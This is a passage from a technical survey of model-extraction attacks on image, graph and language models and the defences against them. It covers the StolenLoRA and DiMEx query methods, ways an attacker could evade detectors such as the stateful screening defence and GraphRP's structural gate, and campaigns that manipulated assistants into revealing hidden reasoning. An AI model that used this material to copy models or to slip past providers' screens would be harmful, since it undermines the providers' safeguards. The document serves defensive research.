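On CIFAR-10, the generated images were nearly as useful to the attacker as the real training set. The skin cancer result is less alarming than it looks because the model only decides whether a lesion is a melanoma, and noise alone produced a clone with 82.3% accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a generator can imitate medical images.

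Stable Diffusion may have been trained on CIFAR-10, so Ye and colleagues built a new dataset of cats, dogs and birds from ten videos. Their clone reached 86.1% accuracy. Although the generator probably hadn't been trained on these particular images, it had certainly been trained on others of cats, dogs and birds. The result may therefore not carry over to images of a rare eye disease or a defect in an industrial part.

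In one CIFAR-10 test, the noisy copies also raised clone accuracy from 67.2% to 80.6%. Noisy pictures are easier to tell from photographs, so a victim model with OOD training might answer many of them falsely, but Ye and colleagues did not test such a model. They tested two other defenses. GPT-4o caught about half of the synthetic images when asked to pick them out, and adding random noise to the probabilities lowered CIFAR-10 clone accuracy from 81.6% to 74.5%.

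Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), whose group also built HoneypotNet, used generated images for an attack in *StolenLoRA*. They copied models that their owners had adapted from a public network with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A language model wrote varied descriptions of each class, and an image generator drew them. The best result was on indoor scenes, where the clone reached 96.60% of its victim model's accuracy with 10,000 queries.

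That clone started from the same public network as the victim model, which made copying easier. When the attacker started from a different network, the best clone of the indoor-scene model reached 76.09% of the victim's accuracy. Realistic queries helped a lot in that harder setting. On 200 bird species, StolenLoRA produced a clone with 50.14% accuracy, compared with 6.77% for Knockoff Nets.

Wang and colleagues also measured how close the queries were to the victim model's data, using a distance that compares the means and covariances of image features. For birds, the distance was 2.14 for StolenLoRA's images, 51.44 for Knockoff Nets' photographs and 220.53 for queries from the 2020 generator attack. D-ADD, which screens accounts, computes the same kind of distance for each class, so StolenLoRA's queries would probably be much harder for it to detect than the ones it caught in its own tests.

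Of these tests, the one in *StolenLoRA* comes closest to testing a diverse ensemble. The defender trains two sets of LoRA weights that both do the task well but give probabilities as different as possible, and picks one at random for each query. On birds, with the attacker starting from the same public network as the defender, this lowered the Knockoff Nets clone's accuracy from 70.90% to 20.78%. The drop was about 23 points for a basic version of the StolenLoRA attack and less than 10 for the full version, which concentrates its queries on images the clone is unsure about and gradually corrects the labels. The defence therefore protected much less against realistic queries, and less still against an attacker who handled the labels carefully. It used no auxiliary data, though, and training on OOD images might have changed the result.

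Generated queries also make misleading answers easier to detect. If the attacker asked an image generator for a beagle and the victim model answers "pug", the answer is suspicious. With Knockoff Nets, an attacker copying a bird classifier might send it a photo of a sofa, and no answer would look wrong because none of the classes is correct. However, the more an attacker relies on the class they requested, the more of the clone's accuracy comes from the image generator rather than the victim model.

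### DiMEx and the first 2,000 queries

A generator that starts from random weights produces noise for its early queries. *DiMEx* avoids this by searching the latent space of Stable Diffusion, so even the first queries look like pictures. The search favours images for which the victim model's answer is uncertain. The table gives the percentage agreement with the victim model for an attacker who receives only hard labels.

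| Victim model's task | Queries | Knockoff Nets | 2020 generator attack | DiMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2,000 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 52.1 |
| House numbers | 100,000 | 91.2 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 35.4 | 25.1 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 79.2 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 59.4 |

DiMEx leads at 2,000 queries, but its clone is a poor copy that agrees with the original on 52.1% of house numbers. By 100,000 queries, the older generator attack is ahead on house numbers and CIFAR-10.

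These results need caution. The 2020 attack was built for soft labels, yet in these comparisons its CIFAR-10 clone reaches 85.2% agreement using 100,000 hard labels, far above the accuracy it reached in Nguyen and colleagues' rerun with at least 20 million queries. DiMEx's own hard-label results are also difficult to attribute to its search, because the search measures uncertainty by the entropy of the answer, which is always zero when the answer has no probabilities.

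*DiMEx* concludes that latent-space search makes traditional OOD defences obsolete, but it tests no victim model with OOD training. A natural-looking picture can still be OOD, as a photograph of a kitchen is for a house-number classifier. Knockoff Nets sends natural photographs too, and several retrained models considerably reduced its clones' accuracy. Adaptive Misinformation might even do well against DiMEx, because DiMEx searches for queries that make the victim model uncertain, and this defence answers those queries falsely. StolenLoRA is a more serious challenge than DiMEx because it generates images of the victim model's own classes.

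### Defences that drop the assumption

Cheng and colleagues designed MISLEADER to work without knowing whether a query is OOD. Let $V_0$ be the original model, $V$ the defended one, $C$ a simulated clone and $\tilde P$ the training images after random cropping, flipping, distortion and recolouring. The defender solves

$$\min_{V}\,\max_{C}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\mathcal L(V_0(x),V(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde P}\big[\mathcal L(C(x),V(x))\big]$$

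Training is a two-level optimization problem. The clone learns to match the defended model on the altered images, while the defended model learns to stay close to the original model on real images and move away from the clone on altered ones. In practice, the clone takes several training steps, then the defended model takes one, and the cycle repeats.

This works only if the simulated clone is imperfect. If it could match any defended model exactly, the right-hand term would always be zero and the defender would learn nothing from it. A real attacker's task is also easier than the simulated clone's, because the defended model stops changing once it is deployed.

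The defender trains three networks with different architectures in this way and returns the average of their probabilities. Cheng and colleagues found that a clone does best when it shares the defended model's architecture, and no single clone can share all three architectures. The table shows clone accuracy, in per cent, against MISLEADER and against the best earlier defence in each of their tests.

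| Attack | CIFAR-10: none | Best earlier | MISLEADER | CIFAR-100: none | Best earlier | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 generator attack, soft labels | 87.36 | 46.57 | 40.70 | 58.72 | 18.03 | 15.28 |
| DFMS-HL, hard labels | 84.67 | 73.93 | 71.04 | 72.57 | 52.98 | 55.82 |
| Knockoff Nets | 85.39 | 59.18 | 54.85 | 53.04 | 34.67 | 28.76 |

The attacker's best option is again the hard-label attack, which still produces a clone with 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the defense, accuracy for honest users rose from 94.91% to 95.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 78.15% on CIFAR-100. The defense averages three networks, which usually improves accuracy by itself, so an undefended ensemble would be a fairer comparison.

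None of these attacks tests MISLEADER's distinguishing claim, that it works against realistic queries. Two use synthetic queries from trained generators. Cheng and colleagues describe the Knockoff Nets queries as similar to the training data, but their figures for the undefended models match those of Kariyappa and colleagues, whose attacker sent pictures of clothing to the digit classifier. MISLEADER may still work against realistic queries, but it was tested on the kind of attack that older defences already assumed.

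*DiMEx* proposes a screening defence, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble. The provider first runs each query through several small models, each trained on part of the data, and flags the query if too few of them agree with the victim model. The provider then computes the steps between the features $h_t$ of recent queries, $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$. If successive steps keep pointing in the same direction, the sender is probably searching for something. On CIFAR-10, the agreement check alone cut the attack success rate from 84.9% to 55.4%, the direction check alone to 41.2%, and both together to 21.6%. Accuracy for honest users fell by 1.4%, and the time per query rose from 12.4 to 14.2 milliseconds.

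*DiMEx* expects the cosine between successive steps to be about zero for honest users. For independent queries it should be nearer −0.5, because each query ends one step and begins the next:

$$\mathbb{E}[v_t\cdot v_{t-1}]=-\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_t\rVert^2=2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. This makes independent honest queries easier to tell from a steady search. But a customer who sends successive frames of a video also moves steadily in one direction, and might trigger an alarm. The check also needs to see an attacker's queries in order, so spreading them over many accounts would weaken it. StolenLoRA's basic version, which draws its images without any search, should leave no such trail.

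*ADS-C* assumes an attacker with unlabelled in-distribution images. For each query, the defender uses a small stand-in clone to estimate which changes to the probabilities would most harm a copy, then applies the largest change that preserves the top class. Clones trained on the altered probabilities lost 29.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.4 on CIFAR-100. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who keeps only the top class is unaffected. The defence therefore removes the advantage of soft labels, but the attacker can still use the model to label images as well as before.

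### Moving the false answers closer to the data

A defender could try to catch realistic queries by sampling outliers nearer to the real data. How much this can achieve depends on how far the two kinds of query overlap. Suppose the defence judges each query separately. Whatever rule it has learned,

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}(\text{false answer})\ \le\ \Pr_{x\sim P}(\text{false answer})+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If that distance is 0.3 and the defender accepts false answers to 1% of honest queries, at most 31% of attack queries can get false answers. An attacker who sends 10,000 queries still collects 6,900 genuine ones. For an attacker with real in-distribution data the distance is zero, and the defender can mislead the attacker only as often as honest users. This limit doesn't apply to a detector that pools an account's queries.

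Generated images may be further from photographs than they look, because generators leave traces in the pixels. Model-Guardian caught 94.9% of data-free attack queries while flagging 4.1% of legitimate ones, which implies a distance of at least 0.9 between the two. A victim model could learn to give false answers whenever it finds such traces, but it would have the same trouble as Model-Guardian with real photographs and with generated images from honest customers. The defender would also have to give up training the model on correctly labeled generated images of each class, a precaution that teaches it to answer StolenLoRA's queries correctly.

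Near outliers help most when the attacker sends pictures of related subjects that the model doesn't cover, such as a breed missing from the dog classifier. They help less against a generated picture of a beagle, because "beagle" is the right answer. If the defender moves the boundary far enough inwards to mislead the attacker about that picture, honest users who send pictures of unusual beagles will get wrong answers too.

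If a hospital used the cut-off from Karzanov and Detyniecki's eye-disease test to trigger false answers, it would mislead one honest user in twenty and still give normal answers to four-fifths of the scans showing other diseases, even after training the model on near outliers. An attacker's scans of the diseases the model was built to grade would be even harder to separate from honest users' scans.

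## Does the approach work for graphs and language models?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Graph classifiers have a similarly narrow task but take a very different kind of input, and general language models accept almost any text.

### Molecules and other graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network gives each node a vector, updates it layer by layer using the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and then classifies the whole graph, for example as a molecule that causes mutations. Random noise is risky in such a model because an error at one node spreads to its neighbours.

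GraphRP, the defence in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, freezes the victim model and adds a learned vector to its internal ones. If $H^{(l)}$ holds the node vectors at layer $l$, the defended model uses

$$\tilde H^{(l)}=H^{(l)}+\alpha(x)\,\lambda\tanh\big(\delta^{(l)}\big)$$

The vector $\delta^{(l)}$ is the same for every node and every query, and $\lambda$ limits its size. The gate $\alpha(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the structure of the graph $x$:

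1. The model summarises the graph in a short vector of structural measurements, such as the number of edges per node and the eigenvalues of a matrix that records which nodes are connected.
2. It finds the squared distance $d$ from this summary to the nearest of five prototypes, which are the centres of clusters of training graphs.
3. It sets the gate to $\alpha=1/(1+e^{-\gamma(d-\tau)})$, so the gate opens as $d$ rises above the cut-off $\tau$.

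With $\gamma=10$, this gate opens much more gradually than the switch in Adaptive Misinformation. Even a graph that matches a prototype exactly gets a gate value of $1/(1+e^{10\tau})$, which is below 0.01 only if $\tau$ is above 0.46. The summaries are unit vectors, and those of similar molecules should be much closer together than 0.46, so honest users probably receive a little of the perturbation too. For honest queries about mutagenic molecules, the returned probabilities changed by a total of 0.235, out of a maximum of 2.

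The defender trains $\delta$ and $\tau$ with the usual classification loss on real training graphs and the following loss on auxiliary OOD graphs:

$$\max\big(0,\ \mu-\mathrm{KL}(V(x),V'(x))\big)$$

Here $V$ is the original model and $V'$ is the defended one. The loss reaches zero once the answer has moved by $\mu$, so training pushes it no further.

The GraphRP paper does not name its auxiliary graphs, so it is hard to judge how much they differed from the attacker's queries. A defender without auxiliary graphs could sample unlikely structural summaries, much as outlier synthesis samples unlikely features, but would then have to construct a graph that matches each summary. The paper describes this construction as difficult, and GraphRP relies on that difficulty to stop attackers from forging honest-looking graphs. The same difficulty would hinder a defender who wanted graphs just outside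 the training data. Rewiring real molecules would be easier, but many of the results would be chemically impossible.

### How well GraphRP works

The main tests used Knockoff Nets with three clone architectures. An attacker can choose the architecture, so the table shows the most accurate clone under each defence. Accuracies are in per cent. The first three tasks used soft labels, and PROTEINS used hard labels.

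| Dataset | Victim, undefended → GraphRP | Best clone, no defence | Best clone, MeCo | Best clone, GraphRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (mutagenic molecules) | 94.5 → 93.2 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 78.2 |
| ENZYMES (types of enzyme) | 66.3 → 64.7 | 68.5 | 61.9 | 57.5 |
| NCI1 (anti-cancer compounds) | 84.5 → 81.6 | 82.0 | 73.6 | 68.2 |
| PROTEINS (enzymes and other proteins) | 80.1 → 78.9 | 71.6 | 67.7 | 63.3 |

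GraphRP's designers report clone accuracy up to 17% lower than under the best earlier defences, but the largest gap in their tables is 13.7 percentage points. Against the attacker's best clone, GraphRP is only four to five points ahead of MeCo, which uses no OOD data. The MUTAG dataset has only 188 molecules, so if a tenth of them form the test set, one molecule changes accuracy by about five points. Zhenyi Wang, a lead author of the MeCo and DNF papers, also worked on GraphRP, so this is not an independent test of the general approach.

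The 13.7-point gap comes from OGB-MolHIV, a collection of about 41,000 molecules, where clone accuracy was 72.1% under Adaptive Misinformation and 58.4% under GraphRP. But the undefended clone scored 79.2% on this task, while the model it copied scored 71.5%. A clone can beat its original, but such a large lead suggests that the two figures may not measure the same thing. On COLLAB, a set of social networks, clone accuracy was 62.5% under GraphRP, 64.3% under Adaptive Misinformation and 69.8% without a defence.

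GraphRP lowers accuracy for honest users by 1.3 to 1.6 points on three of the four tasks in the table and by 3.0 points on NCI1, although its designers say the loss is below 2%. It adds about 8% to the running time, whereas Adaptive Misinformation more than doubles it. On NCI1, one clone stayed at about 55% accuracy even as the attacker's query budget grew tenfold. This makes sense because the perturbation does not vary at random, so the attacker cannot average it out with more queries.

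The tests against better-informed attackers are less convincing. On MUTAG, an attacker who trained a generator to imitate the structure of honest graphs raised the clone's accuracy only from 60.3% to 61.5%. Another table in the same paper reports lower accuracy for this adapted attack than for the ordinary one. If that is right, an attacker would have no reason to use it. An attacker who mixed 10% of the private training data into the queries reached 63.6%.

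None of these attackers exploited the gate's reliance on structure alone. If an attacker replaces atoms in a familiar molecule without changing which atoms are bonded, the structural summary stays the same and the gate stays mostly closed. An attacker might also find molecules with familiar structures in public chemical collections.

GraphRP comes with a lower bound on $\Delta$, the clone's excess loss over the victim model on in-distribution data:

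$$\Delta\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\tfrac12\,\alpha(x)^2\,\tilde\delta^{\top}I(x)\,\tilde\delta\Big]-2\,\ell_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Here $\tilde\delta=\lambda\tanh(\delta)$, and the *Fisher information* $I(x)$ measures how sharply the model's answer changes when its internal vector shifts. The theorem assumes that the loss is at most $\ell_{\max}$, that the clone copies the defended model perfectly on the attacker's queries, and that the perturbation is small enough for a quadratic approximation. The proof also assumes that the victim model's loss on in-distribution data is about zero.

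As with active watermarking, the bound guarantees nothing when the queries are clearly OOD. Its right-hand side is at most $\ell_{\max}(1-2\,\mathrm{TV})$, which is positive only if the total variation distance is below 0.5. GraphRP's gate separates honest queries from attack queries with a reported AUROC above 91%, which requires a distance of at least 0.57, so the bound is negative in the situation the gate was built for.

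### Prompts that look like ordinary work

A picture of a sofa is clearly outside a dog classifier's task. Inputs outside a general language assistant's task are much harder to identify, because people ask it for recipes, contracts, poems and computer programs in many languages.

AI companies call training a clone on such a model's replies *distillation*, or *adversarial distillation* when they have not allowed it. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 targeted coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning, which customers also pay for. The operators sometimes asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to grade answers against a list of criteria, as honest developers also do. The campaigns' roughly 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, which would not be unusual for a busy customer. Just Security, a law and policy publication, describes a network of more than 20,000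 fraudulent accounts whose operators mixed copying requests with unrelated ones to hide the pattern.

A request to fix a bug could come from a customer or from someone trying to copy the model, so a defence that judges each query separately would mislead both about equally often. Training the model to give false answers to unlikely text would not solve this. A question in Faroese about the dose of a medicine is unlikely text, but the person asking is probably honest and could be hurt by a false answer. An attacker who asks for ordinary Python code would still get good replies.

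Some customers also have permission to train smaller models on a larger model's replies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that because distillation can be either legitimate or adversarial, it is particularly hard to curb copying without discouraging legitimate work. Even a detector that recognised every attempt at distillation would not show which ones the provider had authorised.

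Most defences designed for language models do not rely on identifying who is sending the queries. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is very useful for training a clone. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the probabilities used to pick each next word so that the reasoning becomes poor training material while the model still performs well. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) modifies the reasoning for the same purpose and also adds a watermark.

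These methods can treat every user alike because the provider can spoil the reasoning in a reply, which the user doesn't need, and leave the answer correct. This isn't possible with a classifier that returns only a label. However, according to *Protecting the Trace*, existing techniques need either heavy fine-tuning or a stand-in for the attacker's clone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

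Providers can also hide the reasoning and show only a summary, much as an image service can withhold soft labels. Anthropic tested how much this weakens a clone, according to 许's Chinese financial news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A clone trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second clone was still capable, though it is unclear how much of that ability it had before this training. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tests, and the clone with access to the full reasoning generally did better there too, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

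Attackers have therefore tried to extract the hidden reasoning. OpenAI disclosed one such effort on 30 September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and dated the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models so that the models reproduced the reasoning, without breaking its encryption or accessing stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

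Anthropic described its own countermeasures in October. As 许 reports, they work at three levels:

- Anthropic restricts which accounts, organisations and models can reuse stored reasoning.
- A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing this traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process).

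Early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data copyists harvest by about 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The estimate counts extracted reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), and does not measure the quality of the resulting clones. Clone quality can fall much more slowly than the amount of data, as it did in Shafran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Copyists can also still train on final answers and summaries.

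On 20 November, OpenAI published its countermeasures, which *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists as model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, so the result may not hold for methods they did not try. OpenAI also closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

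Neither company's list of countermeasures includes training on synthetic OOD data, though either could use such a method without disclosing it. The closest match is OpenAI's model training. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, describes it as adversarial training, which normally means training a model on simulated attacks. OpenAI apparently uses it to make the model withhold its reasoning, whereas the defences for image classifiers make the model give false answers.

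Anthropic's low false-alarm rate shows that a screen can work for a language model when it looks for something specific. Honest users rarely try to extract hidden reasoning, so those attempts are easier to distinguish from normal use than copying through ordinary coding requests. A provider could generate more examples of such attempts to train its classifier, but they would cover one forbidden request rather than everything outside the model's task.

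### When the approach could transfer

Training on OOD data requires a task narrow enough for the defender to say what lies outside it. Classifying molecules is narrow enough, and so is detecting intrusions in network traffic, the task Schwarzer and colleagues designed FlowGuard for. Some language models also have narrow tasks, such as sorting a company's emails by department. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure works on text classifiers, although they measured detection of OOD inputs, not resistance to copying.

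The defended model must also recognise its usual inputs from the query alone. A narrow task does not guarantee this. For example, an attacker can send a service that only fixes Python code the same broken programs that customers send.

Honest users must also stay within the usual inputs, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. A chemist might use a mutagenicity model to screen compounds nobody has made before. Some will have structures unlike anything in the training data. GraphRP's gate would open for those molecules just as it does for an attacker's, and the model might label a dangerous compound as safe. GraphRP's utility figures, like most others for these defences, do not measure this risk.
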